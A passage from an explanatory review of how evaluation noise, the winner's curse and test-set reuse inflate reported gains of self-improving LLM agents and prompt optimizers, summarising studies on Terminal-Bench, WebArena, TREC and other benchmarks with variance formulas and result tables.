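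The task sets available for selection were as small as those in the founding work, with 18 tasks for Terminal-Bench and 39 to 70 for each of the other benchmarks. Scores on these sets came from one attempt per task.

### Two sources of variation

A team that runs a method once and evaluates the final version once gets a score $\hat Y$. Let $Q$ be the true quality of that version, meaning its average score over endlessly repeated evaluations, and let $\varepsilon$ be the luck in this particular evaluation. Then $\hat Y=Q+\varepsilon$, and

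$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat Y)=\mathrm{Var}(Q)+\mathrm{Var}(\varepsilon)+2\,\mathrm{Cov}(Q,\varepsilon).$$

For any given version, good and bad luck average out to zero, so luck is uncorrelated with quality and the last term disappears. This leaves

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat Y)=\tau^2+\sigma^2,$$

where $\tau$ is the run-to-run variation in true quality and $\sigma$ is the evaluation noise from the previous section. Comparing two fixed versions involves only $\sigma$. Comparing two methods involves both terms, because each new run of a method produces a different final version.

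Separating the terms requires repetition at both levels. With $R$ runs and $M$ evaluations of each final version, the spread among evaluations of the same version gives $\hat\sigma^2$. The averages for the $R$ versions also differ, but some of that spread is leftover noise, which has to be subtracted:

$$\hat\tau^2=\frac{1}{R-1}\sum_{r=1}^{R}(\bar Y_r-\bar Y)^2-\frac{\hat\sigma^2}{M}.$$

Here $\bar Y_r$ is the average for run $r$ and $\bar Y$ the average over all runs.

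On 53 Terminal-Bench tasks, $\sigma$ reached 4.5 points, close to the 4.3 points that the SWE-bench measurements imply for 60 tasks. On the other three benchmarks, it ranged from 1.0 to 3.7. The run-to-run variation, $\tau$, differed much more, from 0 to 12.3 points. For example, GEPA with GPT-5.4 nano on ALFWorld had a $\tau$ of 7.4 and a $\sigma$ of 2.9, so a single score would have a standard deviation of 7.9 points, nearly all of it from differences between runs. ReasoningBank with DeepSeek-V4-Flash on SpreadsheetBench had a $\tau$ of 0 and a $\sigma$ of 1.6.

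As with the SWE-bench measurements, these figures leave out variation from the choice of tasks, so the requirements below are minimums.

### How many runs a ranking needs

To see how much methods usually differ, Zeng and colleagues collected 171 results from the main tables of nine papers on self-improving agents. The proposed method beat its strongest competitor by a median of 3.4 points, and half of the margins fell between 1.2 and 6.6 points. None of the results had an error bar, and only six were averages over several runs.

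The number of runs per method needed to detect a true difference of $\Delta$ with 80% power, at the 5% significance level, is

$$N\ge 2\left(\frac{1.96+0.84}{\Delta}\right)^2(\tau^2+\sigma^2).$$

This is the formula of Bjarnason and colleagues with $\tau^2$ added, and it counts complete runs rather than passes over a benchmark. On Terminal-Bench the typical standard deviation of a single score is 4.1 points, so detecting a difference of 3.4 points takes $2\times(2.8\times4.1/3.4)^2$, or 23 runs. The table gives the number of runs needed for each benchmark. Its last column shows how often a results table with one run per method would rank the best of the four text methods first. A random guess would be right 25% of the time.

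| Benchmark | Test tasks | Runs to detect 1.2 points | Runs to detect 3.4 points | Runs to detect 6.6 points | Best of four found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpreadsheetBench | 281 | 33 | 5 | 2 | 67% |
| OfficeQA | 148 | 75 | 10 | 3 | 51% |
| ALFWorld | 67 | 152 | 19 | 6 | 73% |
| Terminal-Bench | 53 | 181 | 23 | 6 | 33% |

One run on Terminal-Bench uses about 43 million tokens. Comparing two methods with 23 runs each would take about 2 billion tokens, not counting tests of the final versions.

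Evaluating each final version many times takes less compute than adding runs, but it reduces only the evaluation noise, $\sigma$. With unlimited evaluations, the number of runs needed to detect a 3.4-point difference falls from 23 to 3 on Terminal-Bench, where most of the variation is evaluation noise. On ALFWorld, it falls only from 19 to 9 because the final versions themselves differ more.

The last column comes from a simulation in which Zeng and colleagues repeatedly drew one run and one evaluation for each text method, then compared the winner with the method that had the highest average over all runs. The results depend on the gaps between methods as well as on the noise. ALFWorld is almost as noisy as Terminal-Bench, but the winner of a single draw is the best method far more often there because the gaps are wider. With GPT-5.4 nano, the four averages on ALFWorld range from 43.0% to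 60.6%. On Terminal-Bench with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GEPA, Trace2Skill and ReasoningBank average 73.5%, 72.7% and 71.9%, and the agent with no changes scores 72.4%. The ranking by average is itself uncertain there, and the methods may not differ enough for the choice to matter.

In 217 of 341 comparisons across all four benchmarks, the gap between two methods, or between a method and its starting agent, was smaller than one standard deviation of a single-run comparison. A few published gains of 10 to 40 points are large enough to detect in one run, but most of these depend on quirks in the grading.

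### Whether helpful changes exist

A loop could also fail because its proposer never writes anything useful. To check this, Zeng and colleagues had DeepSeek-V4-Flash write 100 skills based on 78 recorded attempts at 10 Terminal-Bench tasks. They then tested all 100 skills, without any selection, using 16 attempts per skill on each of 10 other tasks.

Their measure, Quality@K, is the expected success rate of the best of $K$ skills drawn at random, choosing the best separately for each task. Since 16 attempts say little about a single skill, the estimate for a skill with $s$ successes in $n$ attempts is pulled towards the average for the task:

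$$\hat\theta=\frac{a+s}{a+b+n}.$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ act like extra attempts with an average result. Their total is set from the spread among the 100 skills and capped at 100. At that cap, a skill that succeeded in 12 of 16 attempts at a task with a 50% average gets an estimate of 53%, rather than its raw success rate of 75%. Quality@K also accounts for the remaining uncertainty about each skill.

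With a two-hour limit per attempt, Quality@K rose from 49.2% for a single random skill to 61.8% for the best of 100. Some rise would be expected even if all the skills were equally good, because the highest of many noisy estimates tends to be a lucky one. To measure this effect, Zeng and colleagues simulated 1,000 pools for each task in which all 100 skills had the same true success rate, and analysed them in the same way. This "null curve" rose to 58.4%, so only the remaining 3.4 points are evidence of real differences between skills. Under the benchmark's shorter time limits, success rates were lower, but the gap above the null curve was almost the same, at 3.3 points.

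The excess falls to 2.2 points with a cap of 30, where the uncertainty bands overlap, and rises to 6.4 points with no cap. There is fairly good evidence that some skills help more than others, but the size of the difference is uncertain.

A self-improving agent that keeps one version also does not choose a different skill for every task. The best single skill solved 57.5% of its 160 attempts, 8.3 points above the average skill. Zeng and colleagues present this as a sign that broadly useful skills exist, but they do not estimate how large a lead chance alone would produce. A score from 160 attempts has a standard error of up to 4 points, and if 100 skills were equally good, we would expect the highest score to be about 2.5 standard errors above the average. Luck could therefore account for most or all of the lead.

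### Whether scores can find them

A second pool of 100 skills tested the selection step. DeepSeek-V4-Flash attempted 11 Terminal-Bench tasks 8 to 15 times with each skill. Each selector used only the first attempt, except the rules taken from SkillOpt-Lite and GEPA, which used the first two. The remaining attempts measured true quality. Three selectors were model judges that read the record of the attempt without being told whether it had passed.

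| Selector | Picks the better of two skills | Share of accepted skills that are worse than the starting agent |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 50.0% | 30.5% ± 14.0 |
| Test result, one attempt | 49.7% ± 1.9 | 62.1% ± 42.9 |
| SkillOpt-Lite's rule, two attempts | 48.6% ± 2.6 | 59.4% ± 46.2 |
| GEPA's rule, two attempts | 48.6% ± 2.6 | 31.6% ± 14.5 |
| Judge scoring one attempt at a time | 45.4% ± 4.5 | 39.9% ± 17.5 |
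| Judge comparing two attempts | 49.0% ± 2.2 | 57.6% ± 23.3 |
| Judge listing errors first | 46.9% ± 3.5 | 39.0% ± 15.6 |

No selector picked the better skill more than half the time, and choosing from 100 skills gave no better results than choosing from a few. The correlation between the ranking from a single attempt and the ranking by true quality was only 0.054. The false acceptance rates in the last column are much less informative. For the selector that uses a single test result, the interval runs from about 19% to 100%, so the data cannot show whether it accepts more or fewer harmful skills than random choice.

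A result close to 50% is what simple arithmetic predicts for this test, because it compares skills one task at a time. If one skill solves a task with probability $p$ and another with a lower probability $q$, each attempt gives only a pass or a fail, and ties are broken at random. The better skill then wins with probability

$$p(1-q)+\tfrac12\big[pq+(1-p)(1-q)\big]=\tfrac12+\tfrac{p-q}{2}.$$

Even a skill that is 10 points better would win only 55% of the time.

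A real loop is more reliable because it adds up the results of many tasks. If two versions differ by 3.4 points and disagree on a fifth of tasks, as assumed in the previous section, the better one would score higher about 63% of the time on 18 tasks and 72% on 60. These odds are better than a coin toss but still poor for a decision that the loop repeats every round. The judges' failure is harder to explain this way, because they could read the full record of each attempt. However, all three judges used the same model, and a stronger one might do better.

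### What happens over a complete run

Zeng and colleagues re-evaluated finished runs to show how these errors affect a real loop. They took eight Terminal-Bench runs for each combination of two methods (SkillOpt-Lite and GEPA) and two models (DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna). They recovered all 119 versions the runs had produced and evaluated each one again on the same 18 tasks the loop had used for selection, making eight attempts per task instead of the loop's one.

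The loops' own scores showed average gains of 6.9 to 9.0 points, but new evaluations on the same tasks showed changes between +0.4 and −3.2 points. Overspecialisation to those tasks cannot alone explain the difference, because it would not lower scores on the same tasks. The gains on these tasks, too, were mostly lucky attempts, which a rule that keeps the highest score tends to select. One extra success on 18 tasks adds 5.6 points, so a reported gain of 9 points amounts to fewer than two extra successes.

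Reducing the noise seems to help. In another experiment, Zeng and colleagues ran SkillOpt-Lite with 16 evaluations of each candidate instead of one. The average test score of the final versions rose from 61.4% to 64.4%, and the best final version improved from 64.8% to 72.7%. With a single evaluation, an ordinary candidate would sometimes get a lucky score of, say, 80% and become the incumbent. Later candidates could not beat that score, and progress stopped within four rounds. The improvement in the average is more convincing because the best version is a selected result, but neither difference has an error bar. Selection also required 16 times as many evaluations per candidate.

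A cheaper option might be to measure how an agent works as well as whether it succeeds. One measure is the share of its checking commands, such as test runs, whose output would reveal a failure. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the noise variance of this measure was 13 to 57 times lower than that of pass-or-fail results. But low noise is useful only if the measure also responds to real improvement. Zeng and colleagues warn that an agent that checks its work more may not solve more tasks. With GPT-5.6 Luna, AHE caused an 18-point drop in the share of edits followed by a check, but no detectable change in the success rate.

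Selection errors also make separate runs diverge. All runs of a method start from the same agent, so $\tau$ is initially zero. By the last round, $\tau$ was an estimated 2.0 to 4.9 points in the re-evaluations ($\tau^2$ of 4.2 to 24.5). Much of this divergence may be specific to the 18 selection tasks. On the 53 held-out tasks, $\tau$ was only 0, 1.0 and 1.5 points for three of the same four combinations, but 6.0 points for GEPA with GPT-5.6 Luna. An average over 18 tasks also moves more than an average over 53 when a change affects only a few tasks.

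### Memory agents and the order of tasks

Runs can diverge even without an acceptance rule. Ye, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, studied agents that add lessons to a memory after each task and use them on later tasks. They tested ReasoningBank and Agent Workflow Memory, which stores step-by-step procedures from successful attempts. The agents worked through three sets of web-browsing tasks: WebArena (812 tasks), VisualWebArena (910) and SCUBA (267). Each experiment consisted of three complete runs with GPT-5-mini. The memory writer received the benchmark's true verdict on each task, whereas earlier studies relied on a model's guess.

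Three runs of the agent without memory differed by up to 4.4 points on WebArena's 180 GitLab tasks. With ReasoningBank, the gap grew to 7.8 points. The standard deviation between runs rose in 17 of the 24 combinations of task domain and method, and in 11 of those it rose by more than half.

Each standard deviation comes from only three runs, and the 24 cases are not independent because both methods are compared with the same baseline. For example, the two largest increases, 600% and 429%, both come from a domain where the baseline runs happened to have nearly identical scores. Pooling the domains gives steadier estimates. After a correction for the small number of runs, the typical standard deviation is about 1.9 points without memory, 2.4 with Agent Workflow Memory and 3.2 with ReasoningBank. If memory leaves the evaluation noise unchanged, the excess variance implies a $\tau$ of about 1.5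 points for Agent Workflow Memory and 2.6 for ReasoningBank.

Three further runs on WebArena supported the result for ReasoningBank, whose standard deviation exceeded the baseline's in five of six domains. The evidence was weaker with other models, as memory increased variation in 7 of 12 cases with GPT-OSS-120B and only 5 of 12 with Gemini 2.5 Pro. It is therefore doubtful that memory always adds variation, but differences between runs were large with all three models.

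One cause of the divergence is visible in the memories. When a map website failed to load, the agent sometimes estimated the driving distance from coordinates using the haversine formula, which gives the straight-line distance over the Earth's surface. This occasionally produced a correct answer, and the agent saved the trick as a lesson. Some runs saved it early, others late or never, and the earlier it was saved, the more often the agent used it afterwards.

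Task order affected the scores more than repeating the runs did. Earlier studies had followed the benchmarks' numbering, which tends to put easy tasks first. In that order, ReasoningBank raised the WebArena score from 54.8% for the agent with no memory to 56.3%, a gain that was indistinguishable from noise over three runs ($p=0.23$). When Ye and colleagues shuffled the tasks in two ways, ReasoningBank's score fell to 49.8% and 50.7%, an average of 4.5 points below the agent with no memory. Agent Workflow Memory's score fell from 54.1% to 49.1% and 49.8%.

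| WebArena score | No memory | ReasoningBank, default order | ReasoningBank, first shuffled order |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 54.8% | 56.3% | 49.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 40.6% | 40.5% | 37.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.0% | 51.0% | 48.0% |

With GPT-5-mini, much of the loss came from two domains. ReasoningBank's score dropped from 59.3% to about 46% on the GitLab tasks and from 52.8% to about 43% on the shopping tasks, while its Reddit score hardly changed. On VisualWebArena, shuffling lowered Agent Workflow Memory's score by about 2 points but did not lower ReasoningBank's. Ye and colleagues compared all the orders with a single set of runs without memory. This is fair if no task leaves the websites changed. If some do, shuffling could also have lowered the score of an agent with no memory.

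Two other studies found that task order affected scores in different memory systems. In *LifeMem* (2026), an agent using GPT-4o-mini scored 44.1% when similar tasks were grouped together and 39.6% when tasks came in random order. Adding records to the memory in batches of five recovered nearly half of the loss. *The Past Is Prologue* (2026) gives a cleaner test because it freezes the memory after training and scores it on a fixed set of HumanEval problems. Scores still varied with the order of the training tasks, but less so when the system could reject proposed memory updates.

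Ye and colleagues suspected that the memory writer had too little information about the tasks and the environment. For example, it often recommended calling a website's API, although the agent could use only a browser. A grading bug also led to false lessons. In one case, the agent correctly answered that it had spent \$0.00 on a particular date, but the grader marked this wrong because the expected answer was "0". The agent then concluded that it should check for purchases made through other accounts.

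They therefore gave the memory writer the grading criteria, reports of failed clicks and other actions, and a prompt that ruled out strategies the environment did not support. Together, these additions raised the score from 49.8% to 52.7% in the first shuffled order and by 1.1 points in the second, and they did not lower it in the default order. They calculated that this recovered 31% of the loss from shuffling, but both shuffled scores stayed below 54.8%. The grading criteria are also an unusual advantage, since an agent at work is rarely told in writing what counts as success.

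### Where the findings may not apply

The evidence about individual changes comes only from Terminal-Bench, where the agents' scores are especially noisy. Zeng and colleagues built both pools of skills with one model and re-evaluated the runs of only two methods. Other benchmarks or better proposers could produce larger improvements, which are easier to detect. But a stronger model does not necessarily reduce the noise. On Terminal-Bench the median $\sigma$ was between 3.5 and 4.0 points for all three models, and on other benchmarks it fell mainly when an agent already solved almost every task. All the methods kept the model's weights fixed, so the results provide little evidence about self-improvement through training.

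Selection failed in a similar way on mathematics problems. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compared automatic searches for "scaffolds", programs that make a series of model calls to solve a problem. The searches scored each candidate with three evaluations on questions from AIME, a mathematics competition. On the test questions, every scaffold they chose did worse than asking the model several times and taking the most common answer. In ten new evaluations, the winners' validation scores fell. The apparent difference between ShinkaEvolve, an elaborate search system, and random sampling of programs also disappeared, with a 49% probability that ShinkaEvolve was the better of the two.

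Evaluation noise is much less of a problem when the score comes from an exact calculation. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes the evaluator in AlphaEvolve, a system that searches for programs to solve mathematical problems, as deterministic. For example, a program that packs circles into a square is scored by the sum of their radii, and scoring the same packing again gives the same number. With $\sigma$ at or near zero, the search can keep very small improvements without also keeping changes that scored higher only by luck. Zeng and colleagues mention steady gains from program search in areas such as GPU code and Atari games, and leave open whether their hypothesis applies there.

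Even a real gain in score does not show that the search method was responsible for it. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (2026) took 15 programs from partway through searches on mathematical problems and tuned only their numerical settings, using 24 evaluations per program. In 13 cases, the tuned program matched or beat the final result of the full search. Gideoni and colleagues compared ShinkaEvolve with two simpler methods on nine of AlphaEvolve's problems, giving each method a budget of \$20 per problem. Random sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four problems, and a method that showed the model some of its earlier working programs did so on six.

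Exact scoring does not reduce $\tau$ either. When Gideoni and colleagues ran ShinkaEvolve three times on the circle-packing problem with a prompt containing little expert advice, only one run reached the best result the system's developers had reported. With the developers' own prompt, which included expert hints, all three runs reached it. For the comparison across nine problems, they had the budget for only one ShinkaEvolve run per problem, so the ranking of search methods still depends partly on chance differences between runs.

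## Why does the version that is kept look better than it is?

A loop that keeps the highest-scoring candidate tends to keep a lucky one. Suppose ten candidates are exactly as good as the incumbent, and each attempts the same 60 tasks. Some will probably solve more tasks than the incumbent by chance, and the loop keeps the one with the largest lead. The true gain is zero, so the whole lead is an overstatement. Statisticians call this overstatement the winner's curse. Zrnic and Fithian (2024) point out in *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* that selecting the winner also invalidates the usual error bars, which assume that the candidate was not chosen because of its score.

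### The best of several noisy scores

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, derive the size of the bias from a model of a single round. If candidate $k$ has a true gain of $\Delta_k$ over the incumbent, its measured gain is

$$\hat\Delta_k=\Delta_k+c+\eta_k.$$

The error $c$ is the same for every candidate in the round, because they all attempt the same tasks and are compared with the same incumbent. If the incumbent happened to do badly on these tasks, all the candidates look better than they are. The error $\eta_k$ affects only candidate $k$. In the model, the errors and the true gains are independent and normally distributed, and each round uses fresh tasks.

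The shared error raises or lowers all the candidates together, so it has no effect on which one ranks first. The ranking depends only on $\Delta_k+\eta_k$. Let $\lambda$ be the standard deviation of the true gains and $e$ the standard deviation of the candidate-specific errors. The winner then leads the average candidate by

$$\kappa_K\sqrt{\lambda^2+e^2}$$

on average, where $\kappa_K$ is the expected maximum of $K$ draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 1.03 for four candidates and 1.54 for ten. Only a share $\lambda^2/(\lambda^2+e^2)$ of this lead is real, and the rest is luck:

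$$\text{expected overstatement}=\frac{\kappa_K\,e^2}{\sqrt{\lambda^2+e^2}}.$$

On fresh tasks, the shared error averages out to zero and adds nothing.

With 60 tasks and versions that disagree on a fifth of them, the total error in a measured gain has a standard deviation of 5.8 points. In Hu and Tang's experiments, the candidate-specific part made up roughly half of the error variance (44% to 60%). If it makes up half here, its standard deviation is $e=4.1$ points. If every candidate is exactly as good as the incumbent, $\lambda=0$ and the overstatement is $\kappa_K e$. The best of four candidates then appears 4.2 points better than the incumbent, and the best of ten 6.3 points.

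The table extends the example to candidates that differ in quality but on average are as good as the incumbent. All figures are in percentage points.

| Spread of true gains, λ | Best of 4: measured gain | Best of 4: true gain | Best of 10: measured gain | Best of 10: true gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.2 | 0 | 6.3 | 0 |
| 4.1 | 6.0 | 3.0 | 8.9 | 4.5 |
| 8.2 | 9.4 | 7.5 | 14.1 | 11.3 |

Choosing from more candidates helps when they really differ in ability, although the measured gain always rises faster than the true one. Otherwise it only raises the top score, and the best of ten would then lead the incumbent by four or more tasks about half the time, compared with less than one time in five for a candidate fixed in advance. A score of 34 against 30 therefore means little unless we know how many candidates the loop tried.

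The acceptance rule adds a further bias when most candidates are harmful. If a single candidate is 5.8 points worse than the incumbent, which is one standard deviation of the total error, the greedy rule rejects it 84% of the time. In the other 16% of cases, the error is large enough to hide the harm, and the candidate appears about 3 points better on average. The rule therefore overstates the changes it accepts by nearly 9 points on average, even with only one candidate to choose from.

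### How often rewrites help

Candidates were usually harmful in Hu and Tang's experiments. A Qwen language model rewrote its own instruction, which began as one sentence, such as "Classify the question." In each round, it received the current instruction and four items it had got wrong, and wrote four candidate replacements. The benchmarks were TREC (sorting questions into 50 types), Banking77 (sorting bank customers' messages into 77 types) and GSM8K (school mathematics problems). In some exploratory runs, Hu and Tang also scored every candidate on 600 held-out items, which measured each gain to within about 2 points.

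On TREC, between 75% and 100% of first-round rewrites improved on the one-sentence instruction. Later rewrites mostly did harm. Depending on the model and benchmark, only 4% to 39% improved on the incumbent, and the average effect ranged from −0.2 to −13.5 points. Stronger models did little better. The original instruction left a lot of room for improvement, and one rewrite often achieved much of that improvement.

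Hu and Tang also used these runs to check the formula. They divided the 600 items at random into a small selection set and a remainder, chose the best candidate of each round on the selection set, and measured its lead again on the remainder. With 16 selection items, only 1% to 51% of the lead was real. Across nine settings and selection sets of 8 to 256 items, the formula's estimate of this share was off by 0.06 on average, or 0.03 when they replaced the assumed normal distribution of true gains with the observed one. Because the formula's inputs came from the same data, these results support its form more than its ability to predict new runs.

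A harder test used ordinary loops, with $\lambda$ and the average effect estimated from earlier pilot runs. With 16 selection items, changes accepted in the first round were overstated by 9.1 points on average, and the model predicted 9.0. The model was much less accurate within individual settings. It predicted 5.9 points in one setting where the observed average was 1.9, and 7.0 in another where it was 12.9. Each of these averages covers only four to six accepted changes.

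### What reusing the tasks adds

The formula covers a single round on fresh tasks, but most loops score every candidate on the same selection set. An incumbent that won partly because those tasks suited it keeps that advantage in the next round, and later changes can add to it. Hu and Tang define a version's inflation as its selection-set score minus its held-out score. The selection set overstates a whole run's gain by the final version's inflation minus the starting version's.

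With 16 selection items, this overstatement averaged 7.6 points in the first three rounds, 11.8 points in rounds 4 to 10, and 13.6 points in rounds 11 to 20. In the last ten rounds, it reached 7.2 points with 64 items and only 1.7 points with 256. It grew mostly in the early rounds, when the loops also accepted most of their changes.

Rerunning the final version on the same tasks, as Zeng and colleagues did on Terminal-Bench, reveals luck in individual attempts but not luck in the choice of tasks. In Hu and Tang's two classification benchmarks, at most 1.5% of answers changed between runs, so nearly all the score inflation came from the choice of items. Both kinds of luck can affect an agent that fixes bugs.

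### Why the classical guarantees need more tasks

Statisticians studied the reuse of test data well before language-model agents existed. If a team fixes a list of 80 candidates in advance, standard corrections for multiple testing apply. A self-improvement loop has no such list, because the scores of earlier candidates influence later ones. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues call this adaptive analysis in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015), and show how to reduce overfitting to the holdout set by limiting what the analyst learns about it.

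One of their arguments counts bits. Suppose a loop tries one candidate in each of 20 rounds, and the proposer learns nothing about the selection set except whether each candidate was accepted. There are then at most $2^{20}$ possible histories, each leading to one final version. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far a score on $n$ tasks is likely to exceed the true rate, and adding up the risk over all histories with $k$ bits gives

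$$t=\sqrt{\frac{k\ln 2+\ln(1/\beta)}{2n}}.$$

With probability at least $1-\beta$, the final score is no more than $t$ above the true rate. For 20 bits, 60 tasks and $\beta=0.05$, $t$ is 37 points. It falls to 13 points with 500 tasks and to 5 points with about 3,400. Real proposers usually learn far more than one bit per round because they read detailed records of failed attempts. If those attempts come from the selection set, the guarantee is weaker still.

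The best-known method from this work, Thresholdout, requires a holdout set and a training set, which the analyst may study freely. For each hypothesis, the algorithm checks whether the results on the two sets are close. If they are, it confirms only that, but it returns a number with noise added if the hypothesis has overfitted. Dwork and colleagues prove that the number of questions it can answer grows exponentially with the size of the holdout set, as long as the analyst does not overfit too often.

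This growth rate is less helpful when the holdout set is small and the constants matter. *Guaranteed Validity for Empirical Approaches to Adaptive Data Analysis* (2019) gives an explicit error bound for Thresholdout. At 95% confidence, that bound is at least 4.5 times the threshold for "close", whatever the size of the holdout set. With a threshold of 5 points, the bound is therefore at least 22 points, before adding the terms that depend on the number of tasks.

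Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, consider machine-learning competitions, where entrants submit repeatedly and use each score to adjust their next entry. Their algorithm publishes a new score only if it beats the entrant's previous best by a set margin, so entrants learn nothing from small lucky gains. It worked well on submission files from a Kaggle competition. But a later analysis, *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), finds that the number of samples needed grows roughly as $M/\epsilon^3$ for an error of $\epsilon$ and $M$ accounts. Ignoring constants and logarithms, one account and an error of 5 percentage points would require 8,000 samples, and halving the error would require eight times as many.

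All these guarantees must hold in the worst case, including when an analyst tries to exploit the test set. Ordinary proposers should inflate scores less. The bit-counting bound for 16 tasks and 20 rounds is 73 points, while the inflation Hu and Tang measured in such loops averaged 13 to 20 points. With a few dozen tasks, the classical theory explains why reusing the test set is dangerous, but its bounds are too loose to correct a score.

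### How a lucky incumbent blocks later candidates

A lucky incumbent can also block later improvements, an effect Hu and Tang call lock-in. This happened in Zeng and colleagues' SkillOpt-Lite runs. Suppose the incumbent solved 34 of 60 tasks although its true success rate is 50%, and the loop keeps comparing new candidates with that score. A candidate with a true rate of 55% is better, but it solves only 33 tasks on average. If it shares none of the incumbent's luck, it has about a 35% chance of beating 34. Its chance would be about 74% against an incumbent with a typical score of 30.

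However, most candidates are edited copies of the incumbent and may do well on the same tasks. A candidate that inherits all of the incumbent's luck would solve about 37 tasks and would usually win. How strong lock-in is therefore depends on how much luck candidates inherit, which is not specified in the model. It also depends on whether the loop reruns the incumbent each round, which would remove its luck in individual attempts.

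Lock-in may also do some good. When most candidates are harmful, a bar that is too high keeps out many bad changes along with a few good ones. Drawing fresh tasks in each round removes the lock-in but gives every harmful candidate another chance to pass by luck. Hu and Tang tried this in one exploratory setting with 64 TREC items and three runs. With fresh tasks, the loops accepted 33 changes instead of 16, 39% of them were harmful instead of 25%, and the held-out gain was 14.4 points instead of 21.3. These results are only suggestive, because the difference in harmful shares could easily be due to chance and the fresh-task runs also had fewer valid candidates per round.

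Some evidence suggests that lock-in occurs. If the incumbent's luck counts against new candidates, the gains of later accepted changes should be less overstated than the fresh-task model predicts. With 16 selection items, these gains were overstated by an average of 5.2 points, compared with a predicted 9.7. With 64 and 256 items, the overstatement was also about half the predicted value.

It is unknown whether this made the loops miss any real improvements. In rounds 11 to 20 of the exploratory runs, only 1.7% of candidates beat the incumbent on the selection set, while 16% beat it on the held-out items. But only 2.3% of candidates had a held-out gain above 1.8 points, which is about one standard error. The loops may have rejected many small improvements, or there may have been almost none left to find.

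### The pre-registered study

The exploratory runs were confounded because the proposer's examples of failures came from the selection set, so a larger set improved the feedback as well as the evaluation. Hu and Tang then ran a confirmatory study in which these examples came from a separate pool of 256 items. They recorded the design and five hypotheses in a dated plan, which they last edited 13 minutes before the first run. They finished the analysis script ten minutes after the runs began, when 16 of the 336 were complete.

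The study covered four combinations of model and benchmark, with eight runs for each acceptance rule and selection-set size. Every run lasted 20 rounds with four candidates per round, and the study measured the results on 600 new held-out items. The table shows the results for the runs with greedy acceptance, in percentage points.

| Model and benchmark | Held-out gain, 16 items | Held-out gain, 256 items | Final inflation, 16 items | Final inflation, 256 items |
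|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, TREC | 13.7 | 24.2 | 17.3 | 1.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, TREC | 14.0 | 20.4 | 16.6 | 1.3 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, Banking77 | −0.6 | −0.5 | 13.2 | 2.7 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, GSM8K | 1.5 | 3.1 | 19.6 | 4.9 |

The results most clearly support the hypothesis that larger selection sets reduce inflation. Inflation fell by about 15 points in three settings, a statistically significant reduction in each. On Banking77 it fell by 10.5 points, which narrowly missed significance ($p=0.058$).

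Hu and Tang also predicted that larger selection sets would produce better final instructions. This was true for both models on TREC, but on GSM8K the difference of 1.6 points was well within the noise. More accurate selection can only help if the proposer writes better instructions, and little improvement was available on GSM8K, where no acceptance rule or set size produced an average gain of more than 3.1 points.

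Another prediction was that loops with 16 items would make the Banking77 instruction worse, as they had in the exploratory runs. Accuracy fell in four of the eight runs, but the average change of −0.6 points was indistinguishable from zero, while the selection-set score rose by 12.5 points. The last two hypotheses, that more cautious acceptance rules would beat the greedy rule, also failed.

### Stronger models and prompt optimizers

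A one-sentence instruction is an easy starting point, and the Qwen2.5 models are small and old. Hu and Tang therefore repeated the experiment with Qwen3.5-4B, starting from a detailed instruction that the model had written in an earlier run. They also tested GEPA, the prompt rewriter from the previous section, and MIPROv2, which writes a fixed pool of instructions and then searches for the best one. With both optimizers, Qwen3.5-4B did the tasks and the larger Qwen3.8-27B wrote the instructions. The next table compares the gains on the selection set and on 600 held-out items, in percentage points.

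| Method and starting point | Benchmark | 16 items: measured gain | 16 items: held-out gain | 256 items: measured gain | 256 items: held-out gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy loop, detailed instruction | TREC | 14.8 | −1.5 | 6.0 | 4.6 |
| Greedy loop, detailed instruction | Banking77 | 11.7 | 0.2 | 3.6 | 2.0 |
| GEPA, one sentence | TREC | 45.0 | 18.5 | 17.0 | 19.0 |
| GEPA, one sentence | Banking77 | 22.5 | 3.7 | 4.5 | 0.8 |
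| GEPA, detailed instruction | TREC | 25.0 | 1.6 | 3.0 | 0.8 |
| GEPA, detailed instruction | Banking77 | 25.0 | 4.1 | 3.7 | 1.9 |
| MIPROv2, one sentence | TREC | 11.2 | 5.8 | 12.1 | 11.4 |
| MIPROv2, one sentence | Banking77 | 5.0 | −1.6 | 2.5 | 0.1 |

The rows that begin with a detailed instruction are closest to a self-improving agent, which usually starts from something that works. With 16 items, the greedy loop seemed to gain 12 to 15 points but actually gained nothing. The averages for this loop cover eight runs, but Hu and Tang added four of them after seeing the results of the first four, so they treat the combined tests as exploratory. Each optimizer average covers five runs.

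The overstatement in GEPA's scores was up to 1.9 times as large as the formula predicts. GEPA had already used the same items to choose the candidates in its pool, so the final selection was not its first use of them. (The GEPA paper reports its results on separate test sets, so these findings do not cast doubt on its published gains.)

Some of the overstatement comes from the starting score. A small task set can be unusually hard for the starting version, and part of the apparent gain is then just the score returning to its usual level. In the MIPROv2 runs on TREC, the starting program's score on 16 items ranged from 30 points too low to 7 points too high. A baseline is a useful reference only if it is measured on as many tasks as the final version.

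A small selection set can work as well as a large one for finding a good instruction. GEPA's budget limits how many items it can score, so it built a pool of 91 programs with 16 items per candidate, compared with 9 programs with 256 items. The extra search seems to have made up for the poorer selection, and the held-out gains were similar. MIPROv2 chose from nearly the same instructions in both cases, so only the accuracy of selection differed. On TREC, using 256 items doubled its held-out gain but took 16 times as much evaluation. With 16 items, three of its ten runs returned the unchanged starting program because six to nine candidates tied for first and the optimizer kept the earliest.

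All these experiments optimise instructions for short tasks with fixed answers. Hu and Tang did not test agents that use tools or write code. Such agents vary more between attempts, and if that variation is specific to each candidate, the formula implies a larger winner's curse. But an edit to an agent's tools might have a larger true effect than a rewritten instruction, which would reduce the overstatement. The figures for 16 and 256 items should therefore not be read as estimates for SWE-bench.

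### Checking the final version on new tasks

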